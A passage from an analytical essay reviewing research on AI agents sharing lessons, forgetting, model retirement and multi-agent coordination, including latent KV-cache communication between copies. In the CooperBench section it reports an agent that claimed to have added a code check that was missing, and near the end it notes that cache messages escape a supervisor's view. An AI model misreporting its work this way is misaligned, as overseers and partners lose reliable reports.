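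The benefit of sharing also depended on where the lessons came from. The main experiment used the human demonstrations that come with Mind2Web. When the researchers replaced these with the agents' own attempts, including mistakes, ShareMem's score fell by 5.90 points, while the score of an agent with only its own memory fell by 1.53. This cut the advantage of sharing from 4.7 points to 0.3. Private memory in this test held lessons only from other websites, which had less influence on the task to begin with, so its smaller loss doesn't necessarily mean it is more robust to bad evidence. Still, copies at work would learn largely from their own attempts, so the smaller advantage is more relevant to them unless someone checks the lessons first.

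A strict filter keeps out bad lessons, but it also leaves agents with nothing to read about many websites. In another test, agents started with no procedures and learned as they worked, and the system admitted an attempt only if enough of its steps were correct. Raising the threshold from half of the steps to nearly all of them cut the admitted attempts from 192 to 34, and ShareMem's score stayed between 37.8 and 39.0 throughout.

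Hu and colleagues also let agents see other users' preferences, labeling each one and telling the agents to treat it as only a weak hint. This lowered the average score below ShareMem's for all four models on both tests that included preferences. Some agents followed the wrong person's preferences despite the labels and the instruction. One ordered a milk tea hot because another user had once ordered it that way, although its own user's memory specified extra ice. Another booked a business-class flight to Seoul for someone who needed economy. A programming agent put "chx" in a function's name to follow another user's rule, although its own user's rule required the name to end in "_y".

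The researchers looked for such cases among failed tasks in which the agent had seen someone else's preferences. They confirmed misuse in about 3.5 percent of the failures on VitaBench and 3.4 percent on MemoryCode, where the rate for the model Gemma 4-26B was 10.7 percent. These figures may be too low, because a language model screened the failures and nobody measured how many cases it missed. Still, they show that agents sometimes misuse a lesson even when it is labeled with its owner.

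### Passing skills between unlike agents

Agents can also differ in how they work, even when their tasks are similar. In FederatedSkill, three agents learned from a series of business tasks such as production planning and auditing. After each round, every agent sent a central server proposed changes to its library of written skills, and another agent on the server used these proposals to revise each library separately. With three identical agents, the average success rate was 37.4 percent when they learned alone and 45.8 percent when they shared, a gain of 8.4 points. The average gain was 5.8 points with three different models, and 4.8 points when the software around each model also differed.

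So lessons transferred between different agents, but identical agents gained the most. This may be partly because different models work better with different styles of instruction. According to the server's notes, Qwen3.6-Plus did well with short numbered steps, while longer documents confused it but suited the other two models. Exact copies wouldn't have this problem, at least until further training made them different. These results support the optimistic case, although the experiment involved only three agents at a time.

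Yang and colleagues also compared tailored libraries with a single shared skill for each type of task. They used five types, with 41 tasks in all. Their success rates work out to the following numbers of tasks solved:

| Model | Learning alone | One shared skill | Tailored libraries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| GLM-5 | 20 | 23 | 27 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 16 | 18 | 23 |

Giving all three models the same skill helped two of them a little and had no net effect on the third. Adapting the same lessons to each model helped all three. A difference of four or five tasks is small, but it was in the same direction each time.

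SkillClaw used one skill library for all its users. Eight simulated users worked for six days with agents built on Qwen3-Max. Every night, another agent compared successful and failed sessions and rewrote some of the skills. The system adopted a new version only if it did better than the old one in a test. Scores rose in all four categories of work, for example from 22.7 to 34.6 percent in search and retrieval. But in 19 nightly reviews of new text for a category, the system adopted the text only 6 times. The gains are measured against the first day, so they don't show how much the same users would have learned separately.

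In a smaller test by Ma and colleagues, lessons about local details helped most. The agent's success at saving a report rose from 28.3 to 100 percent after one round of learning, because it had been missing details such as where to put the file. Its success at working out deadlines, which takes more judgment, rose only from 41.1 to 48.0 percent. A lesson about where to save a file helps only those who use the same system, and it can harm the work of others.

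### Learning when a lesson applies

An optimist can reply that a large model doesn't have to choose between conflicting lessons. It can learn which one goes with which situation. Let $x$ be a request, $y$ the right response and $c$ the context, such as the shop's policy. A model that never sees $c$ can at best learn the average

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x,c)$$

If 60 percent of cancelled orders come from shops that give refunds, a model that cannot tell which shop it is working for does best by always promising a refund, which is right 60 percent of the time. A model that receives the shop's context $c$ as part of its input can learn $P(y \mid x,c)$ and be right at every shop. On this view, the model can learn the differences between jobs as it learns anything else, and more varied experience makes it better at telling jobs apart.

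Ordinary training gives this reply some support. In the experiment by Douillard and colleagues, workers that each trained on a different cluster of web text did about as well together as workers that trained on random shares. The text of a cooking page makes its topic clear, so the input already includes the context. An agent at work often lacks that context. It may never see the policy that explains why its last ten customers got refunds, and some of what matters may never be recorded at all, as Hayek argued about local knowledge.

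A lesson can direct the agent to look for context that is missing from the request. For example, "check the cancellation policy before promising anything" applies at every shop, even though some don't give refunds for cancelling. ShareMem's procedures work this way. In one of its tests, on programming tasks, adding procedures raised Qwen's score by only 1.37 points when the agent received its user's preferences once, at the start, but by 9.48 points when it could also search those preferences while it worked. This is the best evidence here for the optimist's reply, although the procedures included the agent's own as well as other users', and searching also gave the agent more turns to work on the problem.

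FedWorld instead tries to establish where each lesson holds before passing it on. Each agent turns its experience into short rules that give an action, its conditions and its result. A server counts how many agents' experience supports or contradicts each rule, leaving out agents that could never meet its conditions. It then marks the rule as valid for everyone, for a group or only for its source, or as unresolved. An agent keeps its own reliable rules and takes others only to fill gaps. Hou reports that in two simulated settings this reduced harmful transfers, kept useful ones and raised task success.

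Any such filter will also block some good lessons. Hou expresses the trade-off as

$$\text{net gain} = (1-\beta)\,p_+ - \alpha\,p_-$$

Here $p_+$ is the share of tasks the agent would get wrong alone but a borrowed rule would fix, and $p_-$ is the share it would get right alone but a borrowed rule could spoil. The filter wrongly blocks a fraction $\beta$ of the helpful rules and lets through a fraction $\alpha$ of the harmful ones. Suppose borrowed rules could fix 20 percent of tasks and spoil 10 percent. Sharing every rule gains 10 percentage points, while a filter that blocks 80 percent of the harmful rules and 30 percent of the helpful ones gains 12. If borrowed rules could spoil only 2 percent of tasks, sharing every rule gains 18 points and the same filter gains 13.6. A firm whose copies do nearly the same work should therefore filter lightly, while one that serves very different customers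 needs a stricter filter.

An agent doesn't always use the context available to it. In one FederatedSkill task, agents had to compare two lists of data-center hardware and report the differences under field names specified in the task, such as "decommissioned_servers". The Kimi agent had received another agent's table of field names, which had been correct for earlier tasks about shops, schools and other organizations. The table had no row for hardware, so the agent used generic names and failed the check. The Qwen agent, which had never received the table, used the names in the task and succeeded. The milk tea order also went wrong even though the right answer was available, in the user's own memory.

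Training might stop agents from misusing other people's preferences. The agents that did so had only instructions in their context, and a model trained on thousands of such cases could learn to check whose preference it was reading. A direct test would train one agent on many users' work, with the user identified in every example, and compare it with agents trained for one user each. Wang and colleagues' pooled training is the closest to this, but they don't describe telling the combined agent which user it was working for. ShareMem, FederatedSkill, SkillClaw and FedWorld all pass lessons as text or written rules instead of training a shared set of weights.

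Even a successful test would support only part of the optimistic case. A model that knows when each rule applies can work at both shops, as Patel's picture of one model doing every job requires, but a year at one shop might not make it any better at the other. Patel's hope that a model could become superintelligent by pooling what it learns in ordinary jobs depends on experience in one job improving work in another, and the evidence for that is weaker. In Hu's web navigation test, lessons from other websites helped agents that had nothing better, but once an agent had experience with the website in question, access to everyone else's lessons added nothing.

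## Whether pooled learning escapes forgetting and turnover

Even a lesson that suits a copy's work helps only while the copy keeps it. A developer who restores a saved file of weights years later gets the same model back, but a saved model has stopped learning. If its developer trains it further, new lessons can overwrite old ones. If the developer replaces it, whatever existed only in its weights stays in the old file.

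### What an archive of old versions can do

A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per weight, so a developer could save a version every week and use only about 100 terabytes a year. But an archive doesn't put old skills into the current model. Suppose version 30 handled an unusual kind of tax return well and version 40 handles it badly. The developer can send those returns to version 30, or use version 30 as a teacher when training version 41, much as NVIDIA uses an earlier version of a student model to protect the student's skills. Either way, for each lost skill, someone has to notice the decline and work out which version was better.

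### How new training overwrites an old skill

Researchers first observed catastrophic forgetting in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to Transformer. A model with only two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it predicts whether a customer who cancels an order will get a refund, where 1 means a refund and 0 means store credit:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The input $x_1$ is 1 when a customer cancels, and $x_2$ is 1 when the shop's policy is to give refunds. Both weights start at zero. The model first trains at a shop that gives refunds, where the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 1. Gradient descent changes both weights equally, so each ends at 0.5. The model then trains at a shop that gives credit, where the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 0. Only $w_1$ affects this answer, so training lowers it to 0. The model is now right about the second shop, but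 its answer for the first has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

The model had room for both lessons, since the weights (0, 1) give the right answer at both shops. But the second shop's examples gave training no reason to raise $w_2$. In a model like this one, a training step on a new example changes the answer to an old one by

$$\Delta f(x_{\text{old}}) = \eta\,\bigl(y_{\text{new}} - f(x_{\text{new}})\bigr)\,(x_{\text{old}}\cdot x_{\text{new}})$$

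where $\eta$ is the step size, $y_{\text{new}}$ is the right answer to the new example, and the last factor measures how much the two inputs have in common. The damage is large when the new lesson needs a big correction and uses the same weights as the old one. Language models are far more complicated, but most remedies for forgetting try to reduce one of these two things.

The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. If the toy model alternates between the two shops, its error at the first shop halves each round, from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125, and the weights approach (0, 1). But there is more to replay each time. A developer that trained every week and replayed all its earlier records would process 1,378 weeks' worth of records in a year to learn the lessons of 52. Replaying only a sample takes less computation but may leave out rare lessons. Lin, Zettlemoyer and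 colleagues (*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, 2025) add that language models now go through several rounds of training for different purposes, which makes the right mixture harder to find.

Pooling itself gives some protection against forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton's former student and co-founder Khurram Javed says that updating a whole model on one example damages its earlier knowledge, and that a large batch from many users avoids this. A batch from a thousand jobs works partly like replay, because it contains examples of a thousand skills. But if no customer needed a certain skill this month, the batch has no examples of it, and the update can damage that skill. An AI organization could therefore still lose skills it doesn't use, as Lockheed did, although the cause would be learning other things rather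 than the passage of time.

### Storing new facts in separate weights

Lin and colleagues tried to reduce the overlap between old and new lessons. They replaced one layer of a small language model (1.3 billion weights) with a memory of a million slots. The model uses only a tiny fraction of these slots for each token. To teach it a fact, they changed only the 500 slots that the model used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text.

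They then taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one after another and tested it on a different set of general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89 percent when training could change all the weights, by 71 percent when it could change only a LoRA adapter, and by 11 percent when it could change only the selected memory slots. With the selected slots, the model still learned just as many of the new facts. Updating every slot that a fact used, rather than only the selected ones, still caused catastrophic forgetting, perhaps because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar.

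The adapter result shows a limit to the common advice that freezing a model preserves what it knows. Removing the adapter restores the original model, since the frozen weights are unchanged, but it also removes the new facts. While the adapter is in place, the combined model can be much worse at everything else.

A follow-up, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026), adds memory layers to models that have already finished their initial training and also finds little forgetting. This makes the method more practical because developers wouldn't have to train a new model from scratch. However, the models in both studies mostly learned facts with short answers. A skill such as negotiating with suppliers may depend on far more of the network, so it is less clear that a developer could confine it to a few slots.

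### Learning from the model's own attempts

Some training methods cause less forgetting because they change the model's behavior less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers that someone else has written. They trained dozens of versions of a three-billion-weight model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. Both methods produced similar scores on the new task, but the models trained by reinforcement kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while those trained by imitation lost much more.

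The researchers found that they could predict the loss from how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task:

$$\text{shift} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ and $\pi(y\mid x)$ are the probabilities that the original and the trained model give to answer $y$. This shift accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 percent in a toy network that classified images. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the shift small because it strengthens answers that the model already sometimes gives, whereas someone else's answers may be equally correct but very unlike the model's own.

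Rewards themselves don't seem to prevent forgetting. In the toy network, many sets of labels were equally correct. When the researchers trained the network to imitate the correct set closest to what it already tended to answer, it forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use this idea to teach a model from examples without rewards. The teacher is the model with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example. The student attempts the task, and training brings its probabilities closer to the teacher's. On a test of software tools, the model chose correctly 42 percent of the time without the example and every time with it, so the teacher was much more accurate than the student. Copies at work could use this method to move a lesson from context into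 weights.

The researchers taught one model science questions, tool use and medical reasoning, one after another. With self-distillation, the model kept each skill as it learned the next, while ordinary fine-tuning quickly damaged the earlier skills. They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its initial training. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid that year. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

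| How the model got the facts | All details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the right article in its context | 91 | 100 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Further training on the articles' text | 9 | 7 |

Self-distillation did nearly as well as letting models read the articles, even though those models were always given the right one. It needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The model still lost some earlier abilities. Because the method makes only small changes to the model, it worked poorly when a task required a fundamental change in how the model writes.

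*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes another version of the method, which uses feedback such as error messages. It also led to less forgetting than a standard form of reinforcement learning for a given amount of learning. It did worse in the experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues, where agents learned from streams of related tasks. Without replayed attempts in the context, standard reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 28.8 to 37.0 percent, while self-distillation lowered it to 27.1 percent. The self-distilled agents checked the database less often before answering, possibly because they were imitating a teacher that already had extra information. The experiment scored each new task and did not test whether the agents had lost older abilities, so it doesn't contradict the findings on forgetting, but it does mean that a method can protect old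 skills and still be a poor way to learn a job.

The effect of model size on forgetting is also unclear. Transformer mentions some evidence that larger models forget more, but Shenfeld and colleagues cite studies in which larger models and more initial training reduced forgetting. Most of these experiments used models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models are thought to have.

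### Keeping some lessons out of the weights

A lesson that stays in text can't overwrite anything in the weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, and a search for better written instructions, in which a second model reads failed attempts and proposes changes. The instructions can then hold details of the current task, while the weights hold what is useful more widely. When this system scored as well as reinforcement learning alone, its weight changes had moved it up to 70 percent less from the original model.

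How much the instructions can hold depends on the task. On a test of checking claims against several documents, the model scored 11.6 percent with only the trained weights, 10.6 percent with the new instructions and the original weights, and 21.2 percent with both the trained weights and the new instructions. In mathematics, nearly all of the improvement, from 20.0 to 47.2 percent, came from the weights.

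Agents that keep their lessons as text can also forget, because the context eventually fills up. Mirtaheri and colleagues tried two rules for a full context, one that dropped the oldest attempts to make room and one that kept them and added nothing more. When the agents kept only successful attempts, the rules gave similar results, at 47.9 and 49.4 percent. An agent that works for years would lose its early lessons under the first rule or stop adding new ones under the second, unless it condensed its notes or looked them up from a larger store.

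### When a trained model stops learning

A network can keep its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues documented it in a 2024 *Nature* paper on networks that learned long series of tasks. Sutton said in the interview with Sequoia Capital that this happens because training builds on the variety in a network's random starting weights and gradually uses it up.

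Tiwari and colleagues found a severe case in a language model. They trained it on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the same method to try to teach it to check claims. Its success rate fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400-step test. A model that had learned mathematics with the help of written instructions learned the second task almost as well as a model with no mathematics training. The second stage used ordinary reinforcement learning for both models, so the difference lay in their weights.

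In another test, a model learned three tasks in a row, with 200 steps for each. On the second task, predicting the output of computer programs, reinforcement learning alone raised the score from 18.5 percent to a peak of only 21.1 percent. The combined method reached 39.8 percent.

These results fit Hanson's prediction that accumulated learning makes new learning harder, but they may exaggerate the problem. Reinforcement learning works by comparing attempts that earned different rewards. When every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare, so a model can get stuck at zero even if it could still learn from a demonstration. The tests also covered only a few tasks in sequence. Still, reinforcement learning left a model almost unable to learn its next task, so its good record on forgetting doesn't settle whether a model can keep learning.

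Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own step size, so that most weights barely move when the network learns something new. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, a method he calls continual backprop, to restore the variety lost in training. Javed says developers would have to train a new model from scratch to use these methods. For large language models, the approach is still a plan. The two have founded Oak Lab to develop it and hope to have it working in the next couple of years.

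Until then, the remedy for Hanson's rot should also work here. Developers can retrain an early saved version on all the records, though this takes more compute as the records grow, as replay does.

### When every copy leaves on the same day

Developers retire AI models, even though copies don't resign as employees do. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite user petitions to bring it back (Quartz, 2026). It later scheduled GPT-5.5's removal from ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex for October 14, 2026, about six months after the model's release. Outside developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API, which connects it to their own software, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex*.

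Employees usually leave a firm a few at a time, and those who stay can train the newcomers, but when a firm changes models, all of its copies can change at once. Unlike the temporary workers on López and Suñé's fish-cutting line, though, the new model usually has better general skills than the one it replaces. The firm mainly loses local lessons, such as how one client wants its invoices, which the new model's developer never saw.

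A model that is better on average can still be worse at particular tasks. Suppose the old model handles 80 of a firm's 100 routine tasks and the new one handles 90. The new model might have gained 15 and lost 5, and the firm may discover those 5 only when customers complain. People may also disagree about what counts as a loss. Quartz notes that people who missed GPT-4o were attached to a model that often validated their choices, which a developer may well regard as a fault.

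Further training can even harm the skill it is meant to improve. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical questions and final answers, without the reasoning, its accuracy on those questions fell from 31.2 to 23.5 percent. The model had learned to imitate short answers and reasoned less before replying. A firm therefore needs to test a new version on its own work before switching, much as it would give a new employee a trial period.

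### What carries over to the next model

An adapter usually has to stay with the model it was trained on. LoRA adds the product of two small matrices to a matrix of frozen weights:

$$W_{\text{adapted}} = W + BA$$

An adapter can't be added to a new model whose matrices have different dimensions. Even if the dimensions match, a weight in the same position may do a different job. In the toy model, an adapter that adds (0, 1) to untrained weights gives the right answer at both shops. If the next model takes its inputs in the opposite order, the second weight responds to the cancellation instead of the shop's policy, and with the same adapter everyone who cancels would be promised a refund. An adapter may still partly work if the new model is a slightly retrained version of the old one, for the same reason that merging works best on models with a common base, but the firm would have to test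 it.

Text carries over more easily, because a new model can read the old one's notes on its first day. The notes may not suit the new model as well, however, since the models Yang and colleagues tested did better with skills adapted to each model than with a shared version. Notes can also contain workarounds for weaknesses that the new model doesn't have.

More importantly, the notes may hold only part of what the old model had learned. Tiwari's instructions for checking claims produced about half the combined score without the trained weights, and in mathematics they added almost nothing. A firm that moved only its instructions to a new model would lose the rest, unless the new model already had the missing skill.

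### Retraining the replacement

A firm could restore what it loses by training each new model on its predecessor's records, as in the "Opus 10" example. Human organizations can't do this because a new employee can't relive a predecessor's career. The new model might even learn more from the same records than its predecessor did. In Shenfeld's tests, a model with three billion weights did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary fine-tuning, while models with seven billion and 14 billion weights did better by four and seven points, respectively. If that trend continues, old records could become more valuable as models improve.

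The firm first has to keep the right records. A note that a client rejected a report is of little use without the report, the client's request and the reason for the rejection. Reinforcement learning also needs new attempts by the new model, so the firm must keep a working version of the task and a way to score the attempts. It can keep a programming task with automatic tests, but it can't rerun last year's negotiation with a supplier. Demonstrations are easier to reuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on a set of medical answers had damaged the reasoning model, but self-distillation on the same answers raised its accuracy from 31.2 to 43.7 percent. A firm that keeps its records can therefore benefit from better training methods later.

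The firm also needs the right to train the new model on its stored files. A customer's permission to store files for one project may not cover training a different model, perhaps from another developer, three years later. If the customer leaves and the firm has to delete the files, the old weights may still hold what the model learned from them, but the next model can't learn it. Losing the rights to the files may therefore make no difference until the firm replaces the old model.

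The third requirement is computation, which the firm has to pay for again each time it replaces the model. If it replaced the model every six months for five years and retrained each new one on all the records collected so far, it would process 55 half-years' worth of records in total, although it had collected only 10. It could save money by dropping records of tasks the new model already does well, but it would have to test the model to find out which tasks those are.

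Where records are missing, the firm can give the old model typical tasks, check the answers and train the new model on the good ones, if the developer's terms allow this. It has to do so while both models are available, so the months between the announcement of a retirement and the final shutdown serve much like an employee's notice period. After the shutdown, the firm loses any lesson that existed only in the old weights, even if the developer still has them.

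## Whether identical copies communicate without loss

Copies in one firm would also have to work together while doing their own jobs, with no time for merging or retraining. Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication" between them, because they would exchange internal states instead of words. Most agents today send each other text. In experiments, they often misunderstand one another or fail to act on messages, even when they run on the same model.

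### Equal weights and equal knowledge

Suppose copies A and B have the same weights $W$ but different contexts, $c_A$ and $c_B$. They choose their next output $y$ from

$$P(y \mid W, c_A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(y \mid W, c_B)$$

With equal weights, A and B would behave alike in the same situation, but the weights don't give B any of the information in $c_A$. If A discovers that a payment function returns cents instead of dollars, B keeps treating the amounts as dollars until it reads the same code or hears from A.

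Shared weights make messages easier to interpret, since both copies learned language from the same training. But copy A still has to guess what copy B doesn't know. If A has read 100,000 tokens and sends a 200-token note, the note leaves out nearly everything A read, including details that may matter to B.

A could instead send its whole context. B has the same weights, so reading all of it would put B in the same internal state as A. Text can therefore be a perfect channel between copies, but using it this way takes a lot of context and compute. For 16 copies that have each read 100,000 tokens, the full record is 1.6 million tokens, which would fill most of a two-million-token context. Every copy would have to process it all and then keep up with the others' new work. In practice copies send summaries, which *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes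 as a "coordination tax" on dividing work among agents.

### Two copies on one codebase

In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same codebase. The agents worked on separate machines and could message each other at any time, but neither could see the other's files. The system then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features. The two features usually affected the same code, but the researchers had checked that they could coexist. In the main comparison, both agents in a pair ran on the same model.

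Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some of that decline may have occurred because more features had to work. If each agent adds one feature and the features succeed independently, a rate of 68.6 percent for two agents implies about 57 percent for three and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were lower, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

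The researchers also ran the pairs without messaging. Success did not change significantly, even though agents that could send messages spent up to a fifth of their steps doing so. Messaging did reduce merge conflicts, in which two agents edit the same lines in incompatible ways. Conflicts occurred in 29.4 percent of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 51.5 percent otherwise. But agents can agree on who edits which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines cleanly but never discussed which values their parameters should take, so the merged program failed.

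Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find out why coordination broke down. They attributed 26 percent to communication failures, such as an agent asking its partner to choose between two approaches and getting no answer. They attributed another 32 percent to broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't look at the file.

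The largest group, 42 percent, was failures of expectation, in which an agent clearly explained its plan and its partner worked as if that plan didn't exist. The partner had already received the information, so sending more might not have helped. Khatua and colleagues suspect that training is part of the cause, because developers teach models to distrust claims they can't verify. That is sensible with users who may mislead them but awkward with a partner whose files they can't see.

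These percentages describe only failures. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its taxonomy, which draws on runs that ended in wrong answers. Successful teams may make many of the same mistakes and recover. Some pairs in the CooperBench experiment coordinated well without special instructions, by confirming who would do what or offering each other fully specified options. Khatua and colleagues conclude that models can already coordinate but do so unreliably, and that training on shared tasks could strengthen this ability.

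### When a team does better than one agent

Kim and colleagues tested when a team of agents is worth using instead of a single agent. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models with five ways of organizing the work, on six sets of tasks. They kept the tools and instructions the same and gave each team roughly the same total computation as a single agent. The table gives average success rates, in percent, for four of the six task sets. In the teams without communication, a final step joined the agents' outputs without comparing them.

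| Work | One agent | Team without communication | Team with a coordinator | Team of peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 55 | 63 | 61 |
| Office tasks | 63 | 56 | 62 | 66 |
| Software repairs | 52 | 44 | 51 | 49 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57 | 17 | 28 | 33 |

Teams that communicated did better than teams that didn't in all four kinds of work. But teams had a large advantage over a single agent only in financial analysis, and teams that didn't communicate achieved most of that gain. Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news.

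In Minecraft planning, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. In a team, a coordinator assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third, although only the third agent's work was necessary. The single agent also had everything in one context, so it could not misunderstand a message from another agent.

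Kim and colleagues estimate from all their results that adding agents tends to reduce performance once one agent solves more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This is only a rough guide, because their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results, and the team of peers did slightly better than one agent on office tasks even though one agent already solved 63 percent of them. The teams also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as one agent for the same performance. A firm that can use more computation than the experiment allowed might find teams useful more often.

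Poor transmission also accounted for only a small part of the failures classified in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,642 records from seven systems for running teams of agents. The paper traced 44.2 percent of the failures to how the system was specified, 32.3 percent to misalignment between agents and 23.5 percent to checking the result. Agents withheld information that others needed in fewer than 1 percent of the failures. Cemri and colleagues expect that better communication protocols will often be insufficient.

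The models in that study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old. More recent work gives a similar diagnosis but relies partly on the same evidence. *ToMAS* (2026), for example, argues that agents often receive each other's messages and still fail to combine the information, citing the taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues. Stronger models may combine information better, so the failure rates from 2025 may not be permanent.

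### Sixteen copies and one bug

In February 2026, the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described a much larger project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. Over two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The project cost just under $20,000, and the compiler could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

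The copies had no manager and didn't send each other messages. Each one claimed a task by adding a small file to a shared code repository. If two claimed the same task, the repository's software forced the second to pick another. Every new session started with an empty context. The copies spent significant time working out the state of the project, so Carlini told them to maintain detailed progress files, much as a firm keeps records for new employees.

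This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, because each copy could take a different one. Then the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively a single task. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini solved the problem by using GCC, an established compiler, to build most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and Claude's compiler to build the rest. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the files that Claude's compiler had built. Different copies could now look for different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so he added another method to find those.

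With better communication, each copy would have known that fifteen others were fixing the same bug. That would have prevented the overwriting, but it wouldn't have given the fifteen anything else to do. To give them separate work, Carlini had to find a way to expose several bugs at once. The project is still good evidence for the optimists, since identical copies built something large with hardly any communication. But it doesn't show how much the team gained over a single copy, because Carlini didn't run that comparison.

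### Passing internal states instead of text

Patel's claim is about a different channel, which researchers have started to build. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token in its input. The model stores them in a KV cache, which is in effect its working memory of the text, and uses them to process later tokens.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents pass this memory to one another in a system called LatentMAS. The first agent reads the question, but it doesn't write its reasoning in words. It takes the vector $h$ from its last layer, which it would normally use to choose a token, and turns it into an input for its first layer:

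$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}\,W_{\text{in}}$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ is the matrix that turns tokens into input vectors, $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the final vectors into scores for each possible token, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse, which approximately reverses a matrix. The agent repeats this for up to 80 steps, reasoning without writing text. It then passes its entire KV cache to the next agent, which places it in front of its own. Only the last agent writes an answer in text.

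The method needs no training, but both agents must have matching layers that use the numbers in the same way, so it suits copies of one model. Zou and colleagues prove that the transfer is lossless in the sense that the second agent responds exactly as it would if it had received the first agent's output directly as input. The proof doesn't guarantee that the second agent will make good use of what it receives.

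On nine sets of questions in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, LatentMAS was up to 14.6 percent more accurate than the alternatives and ran about four times as fast as agents that exchanged text. But on an easy science test, Qwen3-8B scored 98.8 percent with LatentMAS and 99.1 percent with text. Zou and colleagues also calculate that, for the Qwen3 models they used, their method could be 236 to 471 times as efficient as reasoning in text. Like Hinton's trillion bits, that figure describes capacity and gives little indication of how much useful information the agents have to exchange.

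A cache passed between exact copies contains nothing that the second agent couldn't compute from what the first one read. The same is true of the weight changes that Hinton wants copies to exchange. Passing the cache takes less computation than having the second agent process the full text, and it preserves details that a summary would leave out.

Different models can exchange caches too, but only with a trained network to convert them. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025), two models read the same question. A small network called the fuser converts the first model's cache into a form the second can use and adds it to the second model's own cache. A gate at each layer either lets the addition through or blocks it. The researchers trained the fuser on 500,000 examples and left both models unchanged. The table shows the average performance of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights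 on four tests, with help from a Qwen2.5 model of similar size.

| What the model received | Correct answers (percent) | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 37.0 | 0.28 |
| A written analysis as well | 42.6 | 1.21 |
| The other model's cache as well | 48.0 | 0.35 |

Most of the time saved came from not writing the analysis. Part of the gain in accuracy may have come from training the fuser, so the researchers also tried fine-tuning the receiving model alone, which gave 41.5 percent. When the sender was a copy of the receiving model, the score was 46.4 percent, slightly below the result with a different model. An identical copy that has read the same question has little to add, so this test can't show what copies with different experience could teach each other.

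The fuser also has to suit the pair of models it connects, and Fu and colleagues describe connecting many models as an open problem. Exact copies don't need a fuser until further training makes their weights different. Even then they may not need a full one, since DroidSpeak, an earlier system that Fu and colleagues mention, reuses caches between models fine-tuned from the same base.

A cache can also transfer mistakes. Fu and colleagues found cases in which the sender misinterpreted the question and its cache led the receiver to a wrong answer. They list privacy as a possible advantage of sending caches, because the content never appears as text. That would also make such a mistake harder for a supervisor to spot than one in a written message.

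### What better transmission would leave in place

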